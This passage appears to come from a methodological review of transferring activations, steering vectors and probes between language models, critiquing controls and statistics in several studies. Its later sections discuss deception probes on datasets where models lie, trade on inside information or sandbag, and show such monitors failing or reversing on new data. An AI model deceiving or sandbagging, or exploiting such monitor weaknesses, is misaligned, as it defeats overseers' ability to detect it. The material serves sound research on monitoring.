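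The mathematics experiment used a version of this control within one model. Vectors for the most distant language gave 62.10%, about the same as random vectors, and vectors for the nearest language gave 63.59%. The gain grew as the substituted language got closer to the right one, which random vectors alone couldn't have shown. In Syed's experiment, one could map directions for sentiment, formality and response language from Qwen to Llama and subtract each at the length of Llama's native misalignment direction. If these directions removed code from as many answers as the mapped misalignment direction, one would have to look for the cause in Llama or the map. The transfer would be specific if they removed code from almost none while the misalignment direction still removed it from dozens.

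## Translated activations inserted into another model

A steering vector changes only part of the target model's activation, so it can work even if the map that carried it translates most other directions poorly. Replacing the whole activation with a translated one is a much harder test, because the target model has to finish its computation from whatever the map preserved. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes inserting one model's activations into another as a way for models to work together that uses less compute than exchanging text. The method pauses one model at a chosen layer and either replaces its activation with the other model's or takes the sum or mean of the two. The other model's activation can first be passed through a learned linear map.

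Two studies tested such insertions with controls. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) moved activations between models in one family and found no benefit. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) moved them between families and found an effect in one of three model pairs. Neither study transferred an interpretability tool, but every transferred tool relies on a map between activations, and these experiments test how much of an activation's effect is preserved by a map that fits well.

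### From Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M

Zhang and Xin gave both models the same 396 prompts, each with a context, a question that takes several steps of reasoning, and a short correct answer. The two models split text into the same tokens, so every token has an activation in both. Zhang and Xin took the activations about two thirds of the way through the source model, translated them with a linear map, and inserted them at the same relative depth in the target model. They chose this depth before the final run, so the result doesn't come from a search for the best layer.

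The map was trained to predict the target's activations after each was scaled to length 1. The translated and native activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.974, and the map explained 88% of the variance. A component that all activations share accounts for only part of the high cosine. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.974 have a squared distance of $2 - 2 \times 0.974 \approx 0.05$. If that is the unexplained 12% of the variance, the total variance is about 0.45, and always predicting the average activation would give a cosine of about $\sqrt{1 - 0.45} \approx 0.74$, well below the map's 0.974.

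Zhang and Xin inserted the translated activations in four ways: adding them to the native activations with a weight of 0.01, replacing 30% of the native activations with them, replacing the native activations completely, and replacing them completely after stretching the translated activations to the native length. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right phrase as whole words. No condition produced an exact match. The table gives the average over three runs for the conditions that vary between runs.

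| Condition | Correct answers | Change from no insertion, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insertion | 8.84% | – | – |
| Text relay | 8.33% | −0.51 | −4.29 to 3.28 |
| Translated activation added | 9.26% | +0.42 | −0.42 to 1.26 |
| 30% replaced | 4.88% | −3.96 | −5.47 to −2.44 |
| Fully replaced | 0.25% | −8.59 | −10.19 to −6.99 |
| Fully replaced, length corrected | 0.76% | −8.08 | −9.68 to −6.57 |
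| Target's own activation | 8.84% | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Random, native length | 0.00% | −8.84 | −10.52 to −7.24 |
| Zero | 0.25% | −8.59 | −11.62 to −6.06 |
| Translated, wrong example | 0.59% | −8.25 | −9.93 to −6.65 |

Adding the translated activation makes no clear difference, and replacing the native one with it eliminates almost all correct answers. So a cosine of 0.974 doesn't guarantee that the target model can use the translated activation. An insertion can also have an effect when the cosine is much lower. *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation* (Yang and Eshraghian, 2025) reports that a 30% blend steers the output without destabilising it, despite a cosine of only 0.538 between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The two results don't directly conflict, because an insertion can steer what a model writes without helping it answer questions.

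The result for addition is weaker evidence than it seems. The translated activations had an average length of 0.85, and the native ones 68.7. Adding a translated activation with a weight of 0.01 therefore moves the native one by about 0.01% of its length, or by 1% if Zhang and Xin first rescaled the translated activation to the native length. Wu and colleagues' steering vectors moved activations by 12 to 27%. Almost any vector added at Zhang and Xin's strength would leave the score near its starting point, whether or not it contained useful information.

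### Reinserting the target's own activation

The most basic control passes the target model's own activation through the insertion code and puts it back where it came from, which should leave the score unchanged. Here the score stayed at 8.84%, and the interval of exactly zero means that every question was scored the same with and without the insertion. This is a positive control for the insertion code, where a bug could also have explained why the translated activations failed. Writing to the wrong layer, shifting the tokens by one place or losing precision would probably have changed the answers.

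Code that silently did nothing would also pass this control, so the zero and random activations are needed as conditions in which the insertion must change something. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses the same pair of controls within single models. It checks the procedure with self-replacement and compares the effect of real activations with that of random perturbations of equal norm.

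Self-insertion doesn't test the map, however. A more informative version would add random error to the target's own activation until its cosine with the original fell to 0.974. The part of that error at right angles to the activation would be about 23% of the activation's length. If the target still answered as before, the size of the map's error couldn't explain the damage, and the error's direction would be the next thing to check. If the score collapsed, a cosine of 0.974 would be too low for this layer.

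### Zero, random and mismatched activations

Inserting a zero activation removes all information at the chosen layer and leaves one correct answer out of 396. Full replacement without the length correction also leaves one correct answer per run, as expected, since an activation of length 0.85 is close to zero compared with one of length 68.7. The later layers normalise their input, so they can still use the short activation's direction, but they add outputs of their usual size to it, which presumably soon outweigh it.

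The random activation had the same length as the native one and produced no correct answers in 1,188 attempts, so the right length alone is not enough. The norm-matched controls for steering test the same point. But this failure was to be expected, because a uniformly random activation is unlike anything the model computes. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a harder comparison, in which random messages have the same mean and variance as real ones. In the Pythia experiment, one could also insert the target's average activation, which has the right general direction but no information about the question.

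The last control gives each question translated activations from another example. The activations have to match the prompt token by token, so Zhang and Xin shuffled them only among prompts of the same length. Thirteen prompts had a unique length and received their own activations back. In a stricter version that leaves these out, the model answers 0.52% of the remaining 383 questions correctly.

Zhang and Xin conclude from this control that "the sample identity of the translated state carries the residual signal". The numbers don't support that. If the example mattered, activations from the right example should do better than activations from the wrong one. With the length corrected, the right activations produced 9 correct answers in 1,188 attempts (0.0076) and the wrong ones produced 7 (0.0059). The right activations would have needed about 17 correct answers to stand out clearly from 7,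 even if all the attempts were independent. They also point out that shuffling is as destructive as replacement, but we would expect that if the example made no difference.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) separates these effects in systems where language models exchange internal states. It compares the current example's message with both a mismatched message and no message. Applied to the length-corrected replacement, the same comparison gives

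$$\underbrace{-8.08}_{\text{right} - \text{none}} = \underbrace{-8.25}_{\text{wrong} - \text{none}} + \underbrace{0.17}_{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}.$$

Nearly all of the change comes from inserting a translated activation, whatever its content, and only the 0.17 points could come from the content. Both parts are worth reporting even when the total is near zero. In one system with a 4B model, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* found two opposing effects that nearly cancelled, though each was clearly different from zero.

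The Pythia comparison leaves too few correct answers to show whether the translated activations contained any usable information about their own example. The 30% replacement would be a better test because it leaves about 19 correct answers and the score can rise or fall. Zhang and Xin didn't run a mismatched version of it. They could also replace 30% with zeros, which would show how much of the loss comes from weakening the native activation. The mismatched examples should have different correct answers, a condition that *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* imposes on one of its tasks.

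### Why replacement might fail

Zhang and Xin attribute the damage to two faults in the translated activations, the wrong length and an error in direction or distribution. Correcting the length raises the score only from 0.25% to 0.76%, so they judge that length contributes little. But if either fault alone is enough to ruin the answers, correcting one will hardly help, even if that fault is serious. One could measure the contribution of length by rescaling the target's own activations to a length of 0.85 without changing their direction.

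Another possible cause is the first token. In pilot work, Cárdenas Piepereit found that decoder-only models (models that generate text from left to right, like all the Pythia models) have an unusually large activation at the first position, which depends little on content, and that replacing it disrupted attention for the rest of the generated text. Zhang and Xin appear to have replaced the activations of the whole prompt, including the first token. If they scaled every activation to one typical length, the first token's activation would have been far too short. Keeping the receiving model's own activation at that position would be a simple way to test this.

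Replacement between models can work better than this. When Chen and colleagues inserted translated GPT-2 small activations into GPT-2 medium, the next-token loss was almost the same as GPT-2 small's own. They fitted their map to the original activations, so it also had to predict the activations' lengths, which Zhang and Xin's normalisation discarded. The two studies also used different models and measures, so comparing them can't identify the cause of the difference, but it suggests that the fitting procedure is at least as suspect as the use of a linear map.

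### A test that could hardly detect a benefit

Zhang and Xin's experiment was much better suited to finding harm than benefit. Without any insertion, the target answered only 35 of the 396 questions correctly, and some of those may not have been real answers. Zhang and Xin audited 65 outputs that a looser matching rule had accepted, labelling them by rule and checking ten by hand. Only 5 were correct, all from the text relay. In 31 others, the looser rule had matched a fragment that wasn't the answer, and in the remaining 29, the right phrase appeared but wasn't given as the answer. The whole-word rule excludes fragments but presumably still counts these stray mentions. Some of the damage from replacement may therefore come from the model repeating fewer phrases from the prompt, which has little to do with reasoning.

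The larger target model also received the full prompt, so the smaller source model could not supply any facts the target lacked. The translated activations could help only if the source had computed something useful that the target had not.

The text relay was meant as a baseline for ordinary communication. The source wrote a text about the context, and the target answered from this text and the question, without seeing the context. It got 33 questions right, compared with 35 when it read the context itself. If text that the target can read produces no gain, there is little reason to expect one from a translated activation. The relay might still have conveyed something, since the target had only the text to go on. Asking the questions with neither context nor relay would show whether either helps. Without that score, we don't know whether the target can use any information it receives.

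A test with more room for improvement would withhold the context from the target and insert activations from a model that received it. The native reference would be the target's own activations, recorded when it was given the context. This is a stricter positive control than putting an activation back where it came from, because it shows whether the information can move from one prompt to another within a single model. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried to transfer computations between prompts by moving attention-head activations within each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the heads tested produced no clean transfer. If whole activations also failed to transfer between prompts within Pythia-410M, a failure to transfer them from another model wouldn't be evidence against the map.

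Zhang and Xin acknowledge most of these limits and restrict their conclusion to one pair of models, one kind of task and one depth. Within that scope, the experiment shows that a map can have an excellent fit and still produce activations that can't replace the target's own. It provides no good evidence on whether translated activations could help a more capable target.

### Retrieval between Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral

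Cárdenas Piepereit avoided some of these problems by inserting a single activation into a nearly empty prompt. The study used three decoder-only models from different companies, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, and FLAN-T5-base, which reads its input with a separate encoder. For each question, Cárdenas Piepereit averaged a model's middle-layer activations over all tokens, excluding the first token in the decoder-only models, and then trained a small neural network to convert one model's average into another's.

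The statistical test used 20 questions that were not used in training. For each question, the network translated the source model's activation, and the translation counted as correct if the nearest of the target model's 20 activations belonged to the same question. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

| Source and target | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 5% |
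| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 15% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 5% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | 5% |

The trained network finds the right question 9 or 10 times out of 20 in the three decoder-only pairs, which is clearly better than chance. The 95% intervals are 40 percentage points wide, so the small differences between the three pairs are not meaningful.

The untrained network has the same layers with random weights, and its low scores show that the retrieval depends on training. This control is fairly easy to beat because its outputs may be far from the target's activations. It might even return the same question every time, which would be right once in 20, or 5%. A network trained on mismatched questions, like the shuffled maps discussed for circuits, would be a stricter control.

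### The effect in one pair of three

For the causal test, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model the prompt "Answer:" and replaced the middle-layer activation of its last token with the translated activation for a question. The target then generated up to 25 tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit computed the target's average activation for the generated text and checked whether that average was closer to the question whose activation had been inserted than to any of the other 19. For the control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated activation of a different, fixed question. With 10 questions and 3 random seeds, each pair of models had 30 trials per condition.

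| Source and target | Right question's activation | Wrong question's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% (7 of 30) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% (0 of 30) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% (0 of 30) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |

In Phi-3, the content of the inserted activation seems to have influenced what the model wrote. The wrong question's activation went through the same network and was inserted in the same place, so disruption from the insertion itself can't easily explain the difference. This comparison also has room to show an effect, unlike the shuffled control in the Pythia experiment.

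The inserted activation influences the topic of the target model's text more than the answer. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and a question about the wheels of a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals. The test would count these as successes if the text's average activation was closest to that of the right question. The test therefore provides evidence that a translated activation can transfer a topic between models, roughly as a steering vector does, but not that the target model can answer the source model's question.

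Cárdenas Piepereit used McNemar's test, which is suitable for paired trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Trials in which both conditions succeed or both fail don't affect it. For Phi-3, seven trials succeeded only with the right activation and none succeeded only with the wrong one. If the choice of activation made no difference, each of these seven would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all seven go the same way, in either direction, is

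$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \frac{2}{128} \approx 0.0156.$$

Because there were three pairs of models, Cárdenas Piepereit corrected the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant. In its simplest form, the procedure multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, with the smallest ranked first. Phi-3 had the smallest p-value, 0.0156, and the other two were 1, so its corrected value is $3 \times 0.0156 / 1 \approx 0.047$.

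This corrected p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With six successes and no cases in the opposite direction, the p-value would have been 0.031 before correction and 0.094 after it. Seven successes would also have missed the threshold if a fourth pair had been tested and shown no effect, since $4 \times 0.0156 \approx 0.063$. FLAN-T5 would have been the natural fourth, but Cárdenas Piepereit dropped it after it failed the retrieval test. Leaving out a test that was never run is legitimate, but the correction has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones, as Chandrahas (2026) emphasises in *evalci*, a software library for comparing model evaluations.

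Cárdenas Piepereit fixed the success criterion in writing before the full run, specifying the number of trials, the measure, the control, the test and the correction. This matters because the result is so close to the threshold. Otherwise, one could have tried different measures or thresholds until one of the three pairs passed. After a pilot, Cárdenas Piepereit added a penalty on repeated words and switched from the first token of the prompt to the last, but made both changes before the full run and applied them to both conditions. Preregistration doesn't make 30 trials more informative, though, or guarantee that the chosen test suits the data.

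### Three seeds are not three questions

McNemar's test treats the 30 trials as independent, but they come from only ten questions, each run with three seeds. The seed changes the random choice of words but not the inserted activation. If the activation for a question about arithmetic pushes Phi-3 towards the right topic, it will probably do so with more than one seed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats related observations as a cluster. If scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, each score counts separately. Seven successes could come from as few as three questions or as many as seven. If we count each question once, according to whether the right activation succeeded more often than the wrong one, the p-value depends on how many questions contributed.

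| Questions with a success | p-value | Corrected for three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.047 |

The p-value stays below 0.05 only if all seven successes came from different questions. Counting by question discards some information, so this test is conservative, but the evidence is clearly weaker than a corrected p-value of 0.047 suggests. Cárdenas Piepereit has published the text of all 180 generations, so anyone can check which row applies. For a new experiment, 30 different questions with one seed each would be better than ten questions with three seeds each.

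Zhang and Xin's intervals have the same weakness. Full replacement and the zero activation both lower the score by 8.59 points, but the interval is 3.2 points wide for replacement and 5.6 for zero. The ratio is close to $\sqrt{3}$, as expected when three runs over the same 396 questions are treated as 1,188 independent comparisons. Resampling whole questions with all their runs, as Chandrahas does, would correct this. The correction wouldn't change Zhang and Xin's verdict, because the harm from replacement is large and the interval for addition already includes zero.

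### The missing native reference for Mistral

Both pairs with Mistral as the target failed, although their retrieval scores were as good as Phi-3's. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes from this that transfer depends on architecture, but Phi-3 and Mistral are both decoder-only transformers, and they also differ in size, training and number of layers. Cárdenas Piepereit lists several such explanations but can't tell which is right. Reduced numerical precision alone is unlikely to explain the failures, since both models ran with 4-bit weights.

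The experiment replaces the activation of a single token in Mistral with a translated average over the tokens of a question. Mistral might be unable to use such an average even if it came from Mistral itself. Cárdenas Piepereit describes no condition that tests this by inserting Mistral's own average activation for the question, so there is no baseline for judging the translated one.

Testing each target model's own activation would take another 30 generations per model. If Mistral's own activation also led to the right question in 0 of 30 trials, its two failures would not be evidence about the maps from Qwen2 and Phi-3. If it succeeded in 12 of 30, the failures would be due to the maps. This test would also make Phi-3's 23.3% easier to interpret. With the wrong question's 0% as the floor, the recovery fraction would be 0.93 if Phi-3's own activation succeeded 25% of the time, and 0.29 if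 it succeeded 80% of the time.

### Similarity scores from untrained models

Before fitting any map, researchers often ask whether two models' activations are similar enough for transfer to be plausible. A common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For $n$ inputs, let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' activations. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then record how similar each pair of inputs is within each model. After centring them, linear CKA is

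$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(K_c L_c)}{\|K_c\|_F\,\|L_c\|_F},$$

which is 1 if both models arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. It needs no map and works for models of different widths.

Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 on three measures, then repeated the calculation after giving both models random weights. The measures were CKA, a comparison of the activations after a Procrustes rotation, and mutual $k$-nearest neighbours, which is the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models.

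| Models, middle layers | Mutual nearest neighbours | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |

Two untrained models score as far more similar than two trained ones on both CKA and Procrustes. Someone who computed only the untrained scores would conclude that the models were in excellent alignment. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate both measures in trained models. That may well explain why the trained scores are so low, but the untrained scores also look too high.

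The number of inputs is a likely reason. CKA is biased upwards when activations have many more coordinates than there are inputs, because each input then resembles itself far more than any other, and the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ dominate the comparison. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random activations with 200 inputs and 8,192 coordinates. Their CKA was 0.976, and 0.001 after correcting the bias. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports the same problem on random data.

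For evenly spread random activations of width $d$ on $n$ inputs, uncorrected CKA should be about $d/(d+n)$, which gives 0.976 for the case Tang and colleagues tested. Cárdenas Piepereit's word lists contain 24 pairs, or at most 48 words, and the two models have widths of 896 and 768. Averaged over the two widths, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.94 for unrelated activations. The untrained models' 0.81 could therefore be entirely due to bias, if Cárdenas Piepereit used the uncorrected formula. Procrustes has a similar weakness, because in a space of several hundred dimensions a rotation can bring a few dozen evenly spread points close to almost any others.

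Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained language models that weren't derived from one another, using 200 inputs. With the correction, CKA was higher for trained models, as expected. It averaged 0.69 for them and 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Much of the similarity therefore arises without learning, presumably because even a random network gives similar activations to similar texts. A CKA of 0.46 between trained models wouldn't show that they had learned anything in common.

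Untrained models are one null for a similarity score, and shuffled pairs are another. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recompute the score for many random shuffles and take a high percentile $\tau$ of the results, usually the 95th. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

which has the same form as the recovery fraction, with $\tau$ as a strict floor and a perfect score as the reference. Shuffling removes the bias from width and sample size. It doesn't remove similarity that comes from architecture and the wording of the inputs, which is what untrained models measure. A claim that two models have learned similar features should therefore beat both.

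Searching over layers raises the chance score further. If a study reports the highest similarity among 24 × 32 pairs of layers, it must also take the highest of the 768 scores from each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to every layer. When Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, the chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is only $k/(n-1)$, whatever the models' widths, so a wider model is less likely to score as more similar just because it is wider.

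## Probes tested on new datasets and in new model families

A probe moved to another model is often tested on new kinds of text too, and either change can make it fail. An informal experiment from 2026 changed only the text. It used three datasets of honest and deceptive answers that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had collected from Llama-3.3-70B. The model plays a role in the first dataset, is a trader with inside information in the second, and sandbags (deliberately does badly on some questions) in the third. The experimenter ran the same answers through five smaller models (Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion), averaged each model's activations over each answer, and trained a separate probe for each model and dataset.

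The mean AUROC on held-out dialogues from a probe's own dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. In the 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. These were native probes, which don't use a map, so mapping error can't explain the drop.

### Reversed rankings

Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored well below the overall mean of 0.468 in all five models: 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273. The other 25 tests average about 0.52.

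An AUROC of 0.157 means that a random deceptive answer outranks a random honest one only 16% of the time. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction, $\delta$ is the mean activation of deceptive answers minus that of honest ones in the new dataset, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with no signal has $w \cdot \delta = 0$ and scores 0.5. The five scores correspond to classes that lie 0.85 to 1.4 standard deviations apart in the wrong order. They are also at least 14 standard errors below 0.5, so sampling noise can't explain them.

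Changing the sign of the scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. Someone with a handful of labelled sandbagging answers would probably notice that the sign is wrong, but someone without any labels would trust the probe and flag the honest answers.

A probe can reverse like this when it relies on something that merely accompanies deception. The role-playing answers are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Deceptive answers might, for example, be wordier than honest ones in the dialogue but terser in the multiple choice. A probe that learned to detect wordiness in one format would then rank answers backwards in the other. The experiment doesn't identify the cause.

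It also lacks a random-direction control, which matters more than usual here because the two classes are far apart. Probes trained on sandbagging reached 0.99 to 1.00 even in the smallest model, so a random direction might well score 0.2 or 0.8. If chance decided whether each model scored above or below 0.5, all five would fall on the same side one time in 16, and probably more often, because they all read the same text and their results aren't independent. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses suitable controls: random probes with the same statistics as the trained one, and classifiers based on simple cues such as prompt length. Scoring these on the sandbagging data would show how far from 0.5 a meaningless probe can score.

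### Other tests of deception probes

Two papers confirm the failure across datasets but suggest that the reversal is less general. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used Apollo's role-playing and sandbagging tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models above. Their role-playing probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, which is weak but in the right direction, whereas the probe in the informal experiment scored 0.157. They read a layer nearer the middle of the network, and their datasets contain different numbers of honest and deceptive answers. Either difference could explain the change in direction.

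They also show that the information is present. A probe trained on sandbagging answers reached 0.869. More surprisingly, a probe trained only on role-playing reached 0.832 when restricted to about 14 of the first 100 principal components. Choosing those components required labelled sandbagging data, so this doesn't provide a way to build a monitor, but it shows that the fault lies in the direction that ordinary training picks out.

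*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found reversals in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, probes trained on deliberately false answers to factual questions scored 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147, from the smallest model to the largest. The 0.753 shows that probes don't always reverse between these two datasets. Kumar attributes the reversals to the geometry of the activations, because retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the new dataset didn't help. That check deserves some caution because it starts from an average of 0.60, while the 27B model's six cross-dataset scores, which should come from the same tests, average 0.42.

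Between 29 and 41% of the factual answers Kumar labeled "deceptive" may have been correct, because the model failed to lie as instructed. The probes detected these as well as the real lies, so the probes seem to respond to the instruction to deceive. The small models in the informal experiment only read another model's answers, so the experiment can't show whether a probe detects a model's own intention to deceive.

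The informal experiment is fairly good evidence for its main point. The experimenter reproduced Apollo's nine published scores from the released data and disclosed that the role-playing probe in Llama 8B had narrowly missed a minimum score set in advance (0.9365 against 0.94). The poor transfer between datasets is credible because two papers agree on it. The reversal still needs to be repeated with other layers and random directions.

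### A reference and a floor for every dataset

How well a native probe works on new data also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct and tested them on two other datasets. The measure was the probe's accuracy minus that of a baseline that always chooses the test dataset's more common class. Llama's probes kept 81% of this margin on new datasets. Gemma's kept −54% and Qwen's −14%, so on average they were less accurate than the baseline. A probe transferred from Llama to Gemma could therefore do well or badly on new data for reasons unrelated to the map.

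The reference score for a transferred probe can differ even between closely related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a base model's safety probe unchanged to models derived from it. On one set of prompts, its AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Probes trained on the derived models scored higher than the base model's own probe in all eight cases, so the reference had risen and the small changes don't show that the probe transferred without loss.

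On new inputs, "native reference" can mean two things. One is a native probe trained on the familiar dataset, which has had the same labels as the transferred probe and is the fair comparison for the map. The other is a native probe trained on the new dataset, which shows whether the information is there at all. For role-playing and sandbagging in Llama 8B, the first scores 0.157 and the second at least 0.99. Suppose a transferred role-playing probe scored 0.20 in that model. Measured against the first reference, its recovery fraction would be

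$$\frac{0.20 - 0.5}{0.157 - 0.5} \approx 0.87,$$

an excellent result for a probe that ranks honest answers above deceptive ones. The map has preserved the probe's behaviour, including its failure.

### Separating the probe's failure from the map's

Testing one probe in both models and on both kinds of input gives four scores. The score in the source model on familiar inputs must be good, or there is nothing to transfer. The other three help to locate a fault:

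| Source model, new inputs | Target model, familiar inputs | Target model, new inputs | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Fails | The probe |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The map |
| Works | Works | Fails | The map, on new inputs only |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Both, or the target model |

A native probe trained on the target model is still necessary in each column, because the target might not represent the property linearly.

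Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, come close to running this design. They don't fit a map. They pass a few hundred shared texts, called anchors, through both models, and describe every new activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. The list of angles has the same length in every model, so a probe trained on the angles in one model works unchanged in another. One of their probes predicts, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the model will get a mathematics problem right. They trained it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

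| | Same model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.3 | 70.5 |

With 50 subtracted from each score, changing only the dataset lowers the score by 20%, and changing only the model lowers it by 12%. On GSM8K, changing the model removes 19% of what remains. Most of the loss on new inputs therefore comes from the probe, with a smaller extra loss because the shared coordinates fit the new problems less well. Without the original model's GSM8K score of 75.3, the whole fall from 81.8 to 70.5 could be wrongly attributed to the change of model.

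On MATH, transferred probes scored 52.4 in GPT-OSS-20B, while a native probe scored 78.5, so the property was present in the model but the transfer lost it. Probes transferred to a 1B Llama model on another task were also near chance, but the native probe reached only 68.2, so that failure is much weaker evidence about the transfer.

### From Gemma to Qwen

A second informal experiment from 2026 changed the model family. The experimenter compared six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters in five pairs. Four pairs were across the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, and the fifth, Llama 1B with Llama 3B, was a positive control. Bias-corrected CKA peaked at 0.18 to 0.22 across families and at 0.91 within Llama. To test whether the low values could be due to chance, the experimenter shuffled the texts 500 times and took the highest score over all pairs of layers each time. No shuffle reached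 the real value, so $p = 1/501 \approx 0.002$. The similarity across families is real, but the test doesn't show whether it is enough for a probe trained on one model to work on another.

The experimenter fitted three types of map on 10,000 passages of general text: Procrustes rotations, ridge maps, and low-rank maps, which pass each activation through a bottleneck of 4 to 256 numbers. The experimenter ran the published probe tests on only two model pairs, Llama 1B to 3B and Gemma 2B to Qwen 1.5B. The two models in each pair have different widths, so a Procrustes rotation can't map between them.

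Within the Llama family, a transferred probe for sports news reached 97% accuracy, close to the native probe's 98.6%. A sentiment probe reached about 75%, against 86.2% for the native probe. From Gemma to Qwen, the sports probe reached 71% and a toxicity probe reached 64%, while the sentiment probe stayed at chance. The experimenter concluded that transfer across families beats guessing but is too weak to be useful, and that models of this size share only coarse features of language across families.

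The positive control worked, but it can't detect one likely fault, which is an error in pairing activations between models that split text into different tokens. Gemma and Qwen split text differently, while the control pair, Llama 1B and 3B, split it the same way. The agreement between the next-token probes suggests such an error. The probes were right 67% of the time in Gemma and 75% in Qwen, so if they were predicting the same tokens, they would have to agree at least 42% of the time. The reported agreement, used as the ceiling for transfer, was 10.3%.

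Studies of larger models contradict the pessimistic conclusion. Sadeghi and Becker kept over 80% of the above-chance AUROC when moving probes between families, including with maps fitted on neutral text. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B with ridge maps fitted on unlabelled text. They restricted each map to the directions used by a bank of 11 probes. Their lower baselines were a model with random weights and a classifier given only which words and word pairs a text contains.

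| Property | Qwen, source | Mistral, transferred | Random weights | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 | – |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |

Sentiment probes failed completely when transferred from Gemma to Qwen, but here they transfer with almost no loss. The Gemma result is therefore evidence about one small model pair and one procedure, and can't support a general claim about transfer between model families. For moderation and jailbreaking, a word-count classifier built from the same labelled texts does better than the transferred probes (last column).

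### What exactly is held out

Testing a probe on held-out examples guards only against memorisation, and the score is unreliable if too few examples are held out. In the deception experiment, a single split left about 17 honest role-playing dialogues for validation, and the AUROC varied between 0.88 and 0.97 depending on the random seed. The experimenter switched to five-fold cross-validation, which tests every dialogue once.

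Testing a probe on held-out topics is stricter, but the test data can still share a format with the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on lies about one subject, such as history, and tested it on others. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But the same template produced the lies for every subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Kumar asked for answers in different styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot. In the 27B model, a probe trained on plain answers scored 0.485 on four of these styles. In a second experiment, a probe trained on plain answers and four other styles scored 0.983, and Kumar concluded that varied training data solves the problem. But the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921, so most of the improvement came from changing the layer.

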